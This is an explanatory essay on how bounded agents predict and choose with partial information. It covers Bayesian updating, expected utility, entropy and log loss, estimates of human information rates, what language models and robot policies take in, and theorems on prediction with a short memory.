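# How finite agents predict and choose with only a small part of the relevant information

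## What does it mean to have only part of the relevant information?

An agent has bounded access when it can observe, remember or process only part of the information relevant to its predictions and choices. This is true of every known agent, including people, animals, organisations and machines. A doctor knows a patient's symptoms and a few test results but cannot see most of the body's tissue. No one in a company reads all the reports it files. Decision theorists and economists study what such agents should choose, epistemologists study what they should believe, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study how to build them. They all use information theory when they need to measure the missing information.

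According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak uses the term "finitary predicament" for the limits on information that an agent necessarily faces because it has a body, sits in one place and works in physical surroundings. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the same idea with an environment that always has greater capacity than any agent it contains.

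An agent here is anything that receives observations, keeps some record of them, and makes predictions or choices. The state of the world is the full description of the agent's environment at a moment. Nobody ever writes down a full description, and the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book laid much of the foundation for modern decision theory, used a smaller one. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains that a state in his sense is a description sufficient to compute the consequences of each act. For someone betting on which horse will win a race, the state only needs to include the winner's name.

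An observation is the part of the world's state that reaches the agent, possibly distorted. The history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on agents that learn from reward, represents the history as an alternating sequence of actions and observations. This sequence grows without end, so an agent with a fixed memory cannot store all of it. Instead, the agent keeps a summary, called the "agent state", which it updates after each observation and bases all its later actions on.

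### Where information goes missing

*Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to separate two ways an agent can lack information. A hidden quantity θ changes over time, and the agent receives only noisy readings of it. The history H is the list of readings to date, and the agent state S is what the agent retains of H, up to a limit of B bits. The agent must predict θ from S alone. Information about θ can be missing from H because the agent never observed it, or from S because the agent observed it but did not keep it. Outside this model, an agent can also have the information it needs in S but not have worked out what follows from it.

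An agent may lack relevant information because it has not observed it. *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory* (Machina, 2003) retells Savage's story of a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl risks the other five, and throwing it away may waste a good egg. Breaking it into a saucer leaves the cook with a saucer to wash, but it shows whether the egg is rotten, which the cook could not learn by thinking. Agents can get some unobserved information through a little extra work like this, but they cannot get a good deal of it this way.

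The deep Q-network, a program that learned to play arcade games from the video screen, is designed to forget old observations. In the simplified version that Lu and colleagues describe, the program summarizes its current situation as a fixed number of recent screen images, and each new image replaces the oldest. Once the last image showing something important has been replaced, the program can no longer take that information into account, except through any effect it had on what the program has learned.

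For the case where memory holds everything and the conclusion is still missing, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example of Savage's own. Someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes that digit, and anyone who knows the definition has, in a sense, all the information there is. Computing the digit may still cost more than the prize. Cherniak's example concerns consistency. A person with 140 logically independent beliefs would have about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations to check for contradictions, which, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The entry has "pairs" of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs; the large figure is 2^140, the number of combinations.)

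These failures can look the same from outside. A pharmacist who misses a dangerous drug interaction may never have read about it, may have read about it and forgotten, or may know both relevant facts and have failed to put them together. A better source would help in the first case, a better memory in the second, and more time to think in the third.

### The ideal agent

Theorists usually compare limited agents with an ideal agent that revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

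Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after an observation o:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

An agent's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, given all it has observed. After a new observation, a hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it made that observation likely.

Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty, with equal probability, and nobody can look inside. A sensor gives the correct reading 80% of the time, whichever state the machine is in. It now reads "sound". A sound machine produces that reading with probability 0.8 and a faulty one with probability 0.2, so the belief that the machine is sound becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80. A second "sound" reading raises it to (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. Each "sound" reading multiplies the odds that the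 machine is sound by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 to 16:1. If the second reading had been "faulty", the belief would have gone back to 0.50.

The rise from 0.80 to 0.94 depends on the sensor's errors being independent from one reading to the next. If a bent needle causes the same error every time, the second reading adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.80.

To choose based on its belief, the agent calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose running a sound machine is worth 10, running a faulty one is worth −50, and leaving it off is worth 0. If the operator's belief that the machine is sound is 0.80, running it has an expected utility of 8 − 10 = −2, so the operator should leave it off. At 0.94, the expected utility is about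 6.5, so the operator should run it. Running the machine becomes the better choice once the belief exceeds 5/6.

Why should anyone choose this way? The standard answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. It asks for an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, and its ranking never runs in a circle.
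- If gamble Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses their order.

Any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory ranks gambles as if by their expected utility. Savage also derived the probabilities from preferences between acts. People violate these axioms in systematic ways, as Machina documents, so the theory describes human choice poorly. It can still serve as a standard for judging choices, much as we can use the axioms of arithmetic to check a sum even though they don't describe how children add.

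Even the ideal agent cannot see inside the machine, but it retains every reading that matters and finishes every calculation. In the workshop its belief state is a single number, which makes this look easy. Lu and colleagues point out that in a complex environment, the number of bits needed to retain everything an agent's history reveals can exceed any fixed memory. The ideal also requires what philosophers call logical omniscience, knowledge of everything that follows from what one already knows, which is why Savage's digit of π is a problem for it. And the agent's probabilities are only as good as its list of hypotheses, which theorists often assume includes the truth (an assumption called realizability).

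### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A coin with two heads has zero entropy. In general, entropy in bits is the sum of each outcome's probability times minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time therefore has an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits.

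Log loss scores a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives heads 80% incurs a loss of 0.32 bits when heads comes up and 2.32 bits when tails does. Over many tosses of the biased coin, the average loss is 0.72 bits. This equals the coin's entropy, because entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who uses the true probabilities. No other forecast does better on average. Forecasting 50% every time gives an average loss of 1 bit per toss, and an overconfident 95% gives 0.92.

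Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Before any reading, the state of the workshop machine has an entropy of 1 bit. After one reading, 0.72 bits remain, so the reading carries 0.28 bits about the machine. Two readings together carry 0.46 bits, less than twice as much, because the second partly repeats the first. These figures are averages, and two readings that disagree leave the operator exactly as uncertain as before either one.

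Forgetting can also be measured in bits. If the operator's log keeps only the latest of two readings, it lacks 0.18 bits of information about the machine that the full history contains. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) defines a closely related quantity called the predictive gap, which is the information about the next observation that an agent's past contains but its memory lacks. When the gap is zero, the memory holds everything from the past that would help predict the next observation, even if it has dropped other information. For the operator's log, the predictive gap is only 0.05 bits, because the next reading of a noisy sensor is hard to predict even with a full record. Forgetting the first reading therefore loses nearly four times as much information about the machine as about the next reading.

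These measures don't account for limits on an agent's computing power. In standard information theory, processing data cannot add information to it, and a remote digit of π has zero entropy, even though a person betting on that digit is uncertain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation alone can create information. For an agent that is uncertain because it has not worked something out, this seems more accurate than an entropy of zero.

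### Why most missing information does not matter

Information is relevant to an agent if having it would change the agent's best prediction or choice. Savage described a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election bears on the purchase. He asks himself what he would do if the Republican won, then what he would do if the Democrat won, and finds that he would buy in either case. The election result is therefore not relevant to this choice, and he can buy without waiting for it.

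Relevance depends on the question. In the workshop, a single reading moves the operator's prediction from 0.50 to 0.80 or 0.20, so it is relevant to predicting the machine's state. It is irrelevant to the choice, because the operator leaves the machine off whatever the reading is. With two readings, both come out "sound" 34% of the time, and the operator then runs the machine. This raises the overall expected utility from 0 to 2.2. Discarding information piece by piece is therefore risky, because items that don't improve a choice individually can improve it in combination.

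The relevant part also tends to be small, mainly because the choice, rather than the agent, limits how much information is needed. Picking one of four options takes at most two bits, however many bits the world contains. *A space of goals* (2021) measures the information an agent needs from its environment to select an action as the mutual information between state and action, which can never exceed the entropy of the action.

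*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that learning the optimal policy, a rule that specifies the best action in every state, provides exactly n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. This holds for a very broad class of rewards, provided the learner starts out knowing nothing about the environment. With ten states and four actions, the policy provides 20 bits. A full description of the environment would take infinitely many bits, because its transition probabilities can take any value on a continuous scale.

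The figure measures the information in the answer, but it is a poor measure of the work needed to find it. Relevant bits are not marked as relevant, so an agent may have to take in a great many others to locate them. Bits also don't measure stakes. Whether the sixth egg is rotten is at most one bit, but five eggs depend on it. Still, the amount of relevant information an agent lacks is a better guide to how badly it will do than the size of the world.

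### Simon's statement of the problem

The modern discussion goes back to 1955, when the American social scientist Herbert Simon attacked the "economic man" of traditional theory in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economic man is a more demanding ideal than the Bayesian one, since he also has clear and copious knowledge of his surroundings. Simon wanted to replace him with a kind of rational behaviour that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". The classical picture, he wrote, requires a definite pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of pay-offs, known outcomes or at least known probabilities, and no unanticipated consequences. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out the computations this requires in choices of any complexity.

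Simon used chess as an example of a choice limited only by computation, since both players see the whole board. Every position is objectively won, lost or drawn, but a player can often say no more than "won or drawn", because eight further moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal continuations. Simon concluded that a theory of choice should take limits on computation as given, and that part of what theorists call the environment may lie inside the organism. He proposed taking the first option that meets a set standard, which was later called satisficing. The phrase "bounded rationality" followed in 1957.

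Simon wrote that psychologists had not yet supplied the empirical knowledge of decision processes that a definitive theory would need, so he based his hypotheses about human limits on common experience.

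## How much of the available information do people and machines take in?

People act on a tiny share of what their senses pick up. The best-known figures come from Zheng and Meister (2024), who estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses gather about a billion. They searched about a century of studies, along with popular articles and Guinness World Records, for activities whose speed they could convert into bits, and ran no new experiments (Neith, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*).

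### Counting the bits in a task

Their first example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, which is two words, or about ten characters, per second. If all the keys on a 32-key keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 bits, since 2^5 = 32. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, given the text before it. Someone who has read "Thank you very m", for example, can easily guess the rest. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 also takes about 10 bits.

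Only differences that change the text count as information here. Hitting a key a little harder, or holding it for 92 milliseconds instead of 91, makes no difference to the manuscript. Without a task, there would be no natural place to stop counting. The movement of someone scratching a toe has more entropy if an observer measures it in microns than in centimetres. Zheng and Meister therefore define the information in behaviour as

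I = H(A) − H(A | C)

where H(A) is the entropy of the person's possible actions and H(A | C) is the entropy that remains once an observer knows the context C, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term measures noise. For a typist who makes no mistakes it is zero, because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

A typist's fingers may limit their speed, so Zheng and Meister also consider blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and each bit of information halves the number that remain possible, so identifying one arrangement takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. If the solving time is included, the attempt took 12.78 seconds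 and the rate falls to about 5 bits per second.

Memory contests give a similar result. In "Speed Cards", contestants look through a shuffled deck and later recall its order. There are about 2^226 possible orders, and the record holder in 2018 looked through the deck in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. Contestants start recalling the order five minutes after they first see the deck, so they must remember it for more than a few seconds.

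The survey gives these rates for some other tasks:

| Task | What the count is based on | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | Digits recalled correctly | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Which of two to ten lamps lit up | About 5 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | Speed and accuracy of the movement | 10–12 |
| Listening to English | Characters heard, at one bit each | About 13 |
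| Reading English | Characters read, at one bit each | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Information density times speaking rate | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | Which object appeared | 30–50 |

The highest of these rates is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Zheng and Meister use it as one. They are trying to explain a hundred-million-fold gap, so a factor of five in either direction makes little difference.

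### A billion bits from the senses

The cones in one eye, the light-sensitive cells used for colour vision, have a combined capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second. Each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million of them.

The number is much smaller at the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre fires 50 times a second and each firing carries 2 bits, the nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a lower estimate of about 10 million, which researchers reached by recording from guinea pig retinas and scaling up to the human eye. The ratio of sensory input to behaviour therefore falls from about a hundred million at the cones to perhaps a million at the optic nerve.

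Neither ratio measures how much useful information people lose, because the sensory figure includes everything the cells could signal, while the behavioural figure includes only what matters to the task. Most of what reaches a typist's eye, such as the grain of the desk, would not change what they type. The sensory figure also adds up the cones as if neighbouring cones never carried the same information.

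Zheng and Meister also calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. If these figures are even roughly right, a lack of storage space doesn't explain why people forget things.

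### Objections to the estimate

The main objection is that the survey leaves out most of what the nervous system does to control the body. Someone standing still constantly makes small muscular corrections, using signals from the feet, inner ears and eyes, without paying attention to any of this. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the findings on conscious tasks were "airtight", but that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates (summarized in Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025).

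Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, shows how this happens even within a task that the survey covers. A skilled cube solver may make only a few decisions per second, such as which face to turn next, but each turn also requires positioning the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting the movement by touch. The measure counts only the decisions. Jiang thinks this makes the low figure less surprising, because the body and the lower levels of the nervous system handle most of the complexity. He also points out that existing measurements cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans that never shows up in behaviour.

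Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, offers a rough calculation of how much bodily control would add. It assumes 14 major joint groups, each with 10 possible positions, recorded 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But the calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely, which is the same mistake as estimating the information in typing from the number of keys on a keyboard. A knee that is bent now will almost certainly still be bent a tenth of a second later. For this set of measurements, 465 bits per second is therefore a maximum, and the true rate could be far lower. Measuring the joints more finely would raise the maximum, and it isn't obvious how finely to measure them.

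The only measurement of automatic control in Zheng and Meister's paper comes from flies. Other researchers had tethered a fly, rotated its visual surroundings and recorded how hard it tried to turn. Zheng and Meister used those recordings to calculate a rate of 0.62 bits per second, roughly a hundredth of the information that a single neuron in the fly's visual system carries per second about the same kind of stimulus. This suggests that automatic control can also be slow. But the measurement covers only one dimension of flight, and they found no attempt to measure the rate for a whole fly.

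In reply to the general point about unconscious processing, Meister agrees that the survey covers mostly conscious activities. He told Neith that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he has seen no evidence for it. The paper gives an example of how little information unconscious learning may involve. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the brain unconsciously stores every scene it sees. It doesn't answer Sauerbrei, because a person can use a signal from the foot to keep their balance without storing anything.

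A second criticism concerns scoring. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites two measurements of speech, which put it at about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds but only about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister themselves acknowledge that the 39-bit figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated from the changes in accuracy that cognitive control, the process that selects what to attend to, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second.

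Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, question whether people process information at a constant rate. They argue that earlier studies found a constant rate because those studies used simple choices, like the lamps. In continuous tracking tasks, they separated the predictable part of a person's response from the part that corrects errors. They argue that the predictable part requires almost no processing by the brain. The error-correcting part, which they treat as a proxy for the brain's processing rate, increased as the task became harder.

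I would put little weight on 10 bits per second as a universal constant, and none on it as a measure of everything the brain does. The claim that people act on a very small part of their sensory input is much safer. Even with the highest rate in the table, 50 bits per second, and the lowest estimate for the eye, 10 million, the eye delivers 200,000 times as much as the person acts on. Adding the full 465 bits per second for posture lowers this ratio to about 19,000. Nobody knows why the deliberate part is so slow. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and he called the reason they can't a deep mystery.

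### What language models and robots take in

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by adjusting its internal settings to fit a very large collection of text during training. When someone later uses it, it also takes in the text in its context window, which is the text it can consider at one time.

Xie and Alanwar report that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer than are in the training text of a large language model. This implies that the training text contains between 400 billion and 3 trillion words. A person reading at 238 words per minute, the average for non-fiction, would take about 8,000 years to read one trillion words without a break.

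A context window holds far less. If it holds a novel of 100,000 words, that is about 500,000 characters, or about 500,000 bits at one bit per character. A person would take seven hours to read the novel and would then answer questions from memory, while the model still has every sentence available when it answers. But the model can't use text that doesn't fit in the window unless that text also appeared in training, much as the arcade-game program can't use screen images that newer ones have replaced.

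A program can also receive information and make no use of it. Xie and Alanwar tested this with robot policies, programs that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. In some training scenes, the layout of the objects was enough to identify the task, so a policy could learn it without using the instruction. The researchers then replaced the instruction with one for a different task. The first policy received the new instruction in every trial but never completed the new task, although it completed 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. A policy from another family followed the new instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither the original task nor the new one in 42%.

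They also gave six vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, cases where the picture and the text disagreed. An ideal observer would rely more on whichever source was more reliable. The models shifted toward the more reliable source, but only 11 to 82% as strongly as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text. The size of a context window is likewise only an upper limit on how much of the text affects an answer. To measure how much of it does, one has to change or move something in the text and see whether the answer changes.

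These figures can't be compared directly with the 10 bits per second, because the human figure is a rate of choices in behaviour, while training text is a total amount of input. Whether people or machines take in more also depends on which inputs are counted. Over 20 years of 16-hour days, a single human eye sends the brain about 4 × 10^15 bits, using the low estimate of 10 million bits per second. Three trillion words of text come to about 1.5 × 10^13 bits. By this count, the person has taken in nearly 300 times as much as the model, despite having met far fewer words.

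Even the figure of one bit per character holds only for a reader who already knows English well. A model at the start of training predicts each character much less accurately. The model's output rate is not a better measure, because the same model produces more text per second on faster hardware without having learned anything more.

### Raw bits and relevant bits

AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Zheng and Meister point out that it therefore extracts about 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. It discards more than 99.999% of its input, but if it picks the right category, it has kept all the information the task required.

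The same distinction matters for people who have lost their sight. Some companies built implants that stimulate the retina with signals from a video camera, but Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work, all the patients remain legally blind. They suggest that a computer should instead identify the people and objects in view and describe them aloud. Speech carries a tiny fraction of the information in a video, but a listener can learn from it that a chair is in the way.

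How useful a few bits are depends on how well the agent selects them. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player who rules out half of the remaining possibilities with each question can find one item among a million in 20 questions. A player who asks about one item at a time needs about half a million questions on average.

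## How much accuracy is lost by seeing or remembering only part of the past?

If accuracy is measured by log loss, lacking a piece of information increases a forecaster's average loss by exactly the number of bits the piece would have added to what the forecaster already knows about the outcome. This follows from the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

Call the outcome Y, the information the forecaster has X, and the missing information Z. The best forecaster who sees only X has an average log loss of H(Y | X), the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. For the best forecaster who sees both X and Z, it is H(Y | X, Z). The cost of missing Z is therefore

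H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X.

Suppose a bus is often late when it rains and when there is a football match. Half of all days are rainy, half have a match, and the two are independent. A passenger can see the weather but doesn't know whether there is a match.

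| Rain | Match | True chance of delay | Best forecast from rain alone | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 30% | 0.17 |
| No | Yes | 50% | 30% | 0.13 |
| Yes | No | 30% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |

The passenger's average loss is 0.926 bits per day. Someone who also knew about the match would lose 0.705 bits, so not knowing adds 0.221 bits. Averaging the last column over the four kinds of day gives the same answer. Each entry in that column is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from using the stated forecast instead of the true chance. KL divergence is never negative, so extra information never increases an ideal forecaster's average loss.

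How much accuracy a forecaster loses by not knowing the fixture list also depends on what else they know. Someone who couldn't see the weather would gain only 0.19 bits from learning whether there was a match. If the club played on every dry day and on no others, a forecaster who saw the weather could tell whether there was a match, and would lose nothing by not knowing the fixture list.

Log loss is only one way to score a forecast, but there is a good reason to use it here. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) start from a modest requirement, which a weather forecast can illustrate. Suppose a hint changes the chance of dry weather but not the ratio of rain to snow. Merging rain and snow into "wet" shouldn't make the hint more valuable, since the hint never helped to tell them apart. But under squared-error scoring,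 merging them raises the hint's measured value by a third when rain and snow are equally likely. Jiao and colleagues prove that for outcomes with three or more possible values, mutual information is the only measure of a hint's value that meets the requirement, apart from a choice of units. With only two possible values, many other measures meet it too.

### Predictive information

For an agent with a limited memory, the missing variable is the older part of its own record. The most that this could be worth depends on how much the past reveals about the future at all. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) call this quantity predictive information and define it as the mutual information between the past and the future of a series of observations. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, and the statistics of the series don't change over time,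 then a past of length T and a future of length T′ share

S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

bits. For a fair coin, each toss adds one bit to every term, so everything cancels and the past reveals nothing. For a series that repeats A, B, C, D forever, the only uncertainty is where in the cycle it starts. Every stretch therefore has an entropy of 2 bits, and the past and future share 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits.

In general, the part of the entropy that grows in proportion to length cancels, as it does for the coin. The remainder is the predictive information, and Bialek and colleagues distinguish three ways it can grow as the record gets longer.

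- It can stay finite. This happens with the repeating letters, and also with any series in which the next observation depends only on the current one. In the second case it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible current states.
- It can grow logarithmically. This happens when the series follows a rule with a fixed number of unknown parameters. With K parameters and N observations, predictive information grows as (K/2) log₂ N.
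- It can grow as a power of the length, such as its square root. This happens when there is always more to learn, for example when the rule is a smooth curve that no fixed number of parameters can describe.

Three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, illustrate this. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with constant strength. In the second, the strength changed every 400,000 spins, so an observer had to learn it again. The third also had long-range influences of many strengths. The total entropy looked like a straight line for all three. Subtracting that line left a constant for the first chain, a logarithmic curve for the second and a power law for the third.

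When a coin's bias is the only unknown parameter, going from a thousand tosses to a million adds only about 5 bits of predictive information, although the extra tosses may take almost a million bits to record. Bialek and colleagues derive the general result that the predictive share of a record shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

A forecaster with a short record predicts the next observation less accurately than one who has watched forever. The extra loss equals the amount by which one more observation would increase the predictive information. For the coin, this is about 0.72/N bits after N tosses. After 100 tosses, a forecaster who started out knowing nothing about the bias loses about 0.007 bits more on the next toss than someone who knows the bias exactly.

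### Why a short memory is enough on average

An agent that remembers only its most recent observations can predict almost as well, on average, as one that remembers everything, provided the past and future share a limited amount of information. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that if the past and future share I bits, an agent using only the last I/ε observations can keep its average loss at most ε bits above that of an ideal forecaster who knows the process and has seen its entire past.

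A blog post with the same title, *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2025), gives a simple version of the proof. It starts with a forecaster who knows the process but forgets everything at the start of each block of ℓ observations.

1. Within a block, this forecaster lacks everything that happened before the block began. The extra loss on each observation is therefore the mutual information between that observation and the pre-block past, given what the forecaster has seen since.
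2. Mutual information obeys a chain rule: the information in a sequence is the information in its first item, plus what the second adds to the first, and so on. The extra losses in a block therefore add up to the mutual information between the pre-block past and the whole block.
3. The block is only part of the future, so this sum is at most I.
4. Spread over ℓ predictions, the average extra loss is at most I/ℓ.
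5. A forecaster who always remembers the last ℓ observations has everything the forgetful one has, and usually more, so the same limit applies. Setting I/ℓ equal to ε gives ℓ = I/ε.

This works because bad predictions are informative. If the short-memory forecaster does much worse than the ideal one on some observation, that observation must contain information about the distant past. The observation is now in recent memory, so it can improve later predictions. Since observations can reveal only I bits about the distant past, the short-memory forecaster can't keep doing much worse for long.

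A hidden Markov model is a common example of such a process. It has an unobserved state that changes at random, and at each step it emits a symbol whose probabilities depend on that state. The past can affect the future only through the current state. With 1,024 states, the past and future therefore share at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and remembering the last 100 symbols is enough to keep the average extra loss to 0.1 bits. Sharan and colleagues also convert their bound into errors in probability, and in this example the short-memory forecaster's probability for any event differs from the ideal forecaster's by less than 0.19 on average.

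The accuracy lost by remembering only the recent past does not depend on how far back the dependencies reach. Suppose a process repeats a fixed loop of 1,024 random binary digits. Each digit then depends on the one 1,024 steps earlier, and the starting point determines every later digit. But someone who knows the loop can almost always find the current position from the last 20 digits, and so predict the next one, because the chance that the same 20 digits also occur elsewhere in the loop is only about one in a thousand.

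The result holds even when the past and future share I bits but a memory of I bits is too small to store everything relevant. Sharan and colleagues cite processes for which the shortest complete summary of the relevant past is exponentially longer than I. The window of I/ε observations can't be made much shorter in general. For some hidden Markov models with n states, any forecaster that uses a window shorter than a constant fraction of log n/ε has an average extra loss above ε.

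### Why learning the short-memory predictor can be infeasible

The theorem assumes that the forecaster already knows the probability of each symbol after every possible recent sequence. An agent that has to learn these probabilities could keep a table with one row for each sequence and count which symbols came next. For sequences of 100 binary symbols, the table has 2^100 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion new sequences per second, the agent would need about 40 trillion years to see them all.

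Shortening the window to 20 symbols reduces the table to a manageable size, about a million rows, but raises the limit on the extra loss to 10/20 = 0.5 bits. The total error is the loss from the missing history plus the error in the estimated probabilities. A longer window reduces the loss from missing history but, for a given amount of data, usually increases the estimation error.

The table seems wasteful, since about a million numbers can describe a hidden Markov model with 1,024 states and two symbols. In principle, an agent could learn to predict such a process from an amount of data roughly proportional to the size of that description, but the computation can be hard. Sharan and colleagues show that for some hidden Markov models with n states and a large alphabet of d symbols, any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with d needs about as much data as the table does,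 on the order of d raised to a multiple of log n/ε.

This result depends on an unproven conjecture about constraint satisfaction problems, which consist of many small conditions on a shared set of variables. The conjecture is that for certain random problems, no efficient algorithm can prove that every assignment of values leaves many of the conditions unmet.

For small alphabets, including the binary one in the example, the proof uses another problem, called learning parity with noise. The learner sees many strings of bits, each labelled according to whether the number of ones in some secret set of positions is odd or even, and some of the labels are wrong. Knowing all but one of the secret positions doesn't help predict the label, so the learner can't find the set by improving a partial guess. Known algorithms for this problem take slightly less than exponential time, which makes this version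 of the result slightly weaker.

*Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) presents a much better method for small hidden Markov models. When the numbers of states and symbols are fixed, the lowest achievable extra loss after N observations is on the order of (log N)/N, compared with 1/log N for the window method. Ignoring constant factors, the extra loss after a million observations would be about 0.00002 bits at the first rate and 0.05 bits at the second.

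The predictor averages over the possible sequences of hidden states, using probability estimates designed for data compression, rather than cutting off the past at a fixed distance. Its extra loss has two parts, one from having to learn the process and one from missing history. The second part is at most (log k)/N for k states, which is small compared with the first. The method also doesn't need to identify the process. For example, if the hidden state almost never changes, the next symbol is easy to predict even though nobody could estimate how often the state changes.

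The improvement doesn't help in the example with 1,024 states, because the method's running time is N raised to a power that grows with the square of the number of states, here on the order of a million. Han and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for larger models, but it again uses a short window, and its extra loss shrinks only as 1/log N. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, they show that no fast algorithm can do much better once the number of states grows somewhat faster than log N. If the number of symbols also grows as a power of N, then for some models no fast algorithm can bring the extra loss close to zero.

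A similar gap appears in a simpler problem. An insurer has a driver's daily record and wants the probability of an accident tomorrow. The times between accidents are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The best possible extra loss shrinks as 1/√N, but it isn't clear how to achieve that rate in reasonable computing time.

### How much the distant past matters in real text

Text doesn't seem to have a fixed amount of predictive information to put into the theorem. Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a passage and concluded that the uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models and much longer contexts. On web text, the models' loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context.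 Poetry was harder to predict, and the loss on it seemed to level off.

Long-range dependence can also be measured in the text without a model. Scheibner and colleagues counted pairs of characters and found small but significant mutual information between characters thousands of positions apart. The differences between genres are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect the models' training data.

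*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow decline mainly to uncertainty about the text's "effective grammar", which falls as more of the text becomes available. By this account, something 10,000 characters back still helps because a reader keeps learning what kind of text it is, much as someone tossing the biased coin keeps learning its bias.

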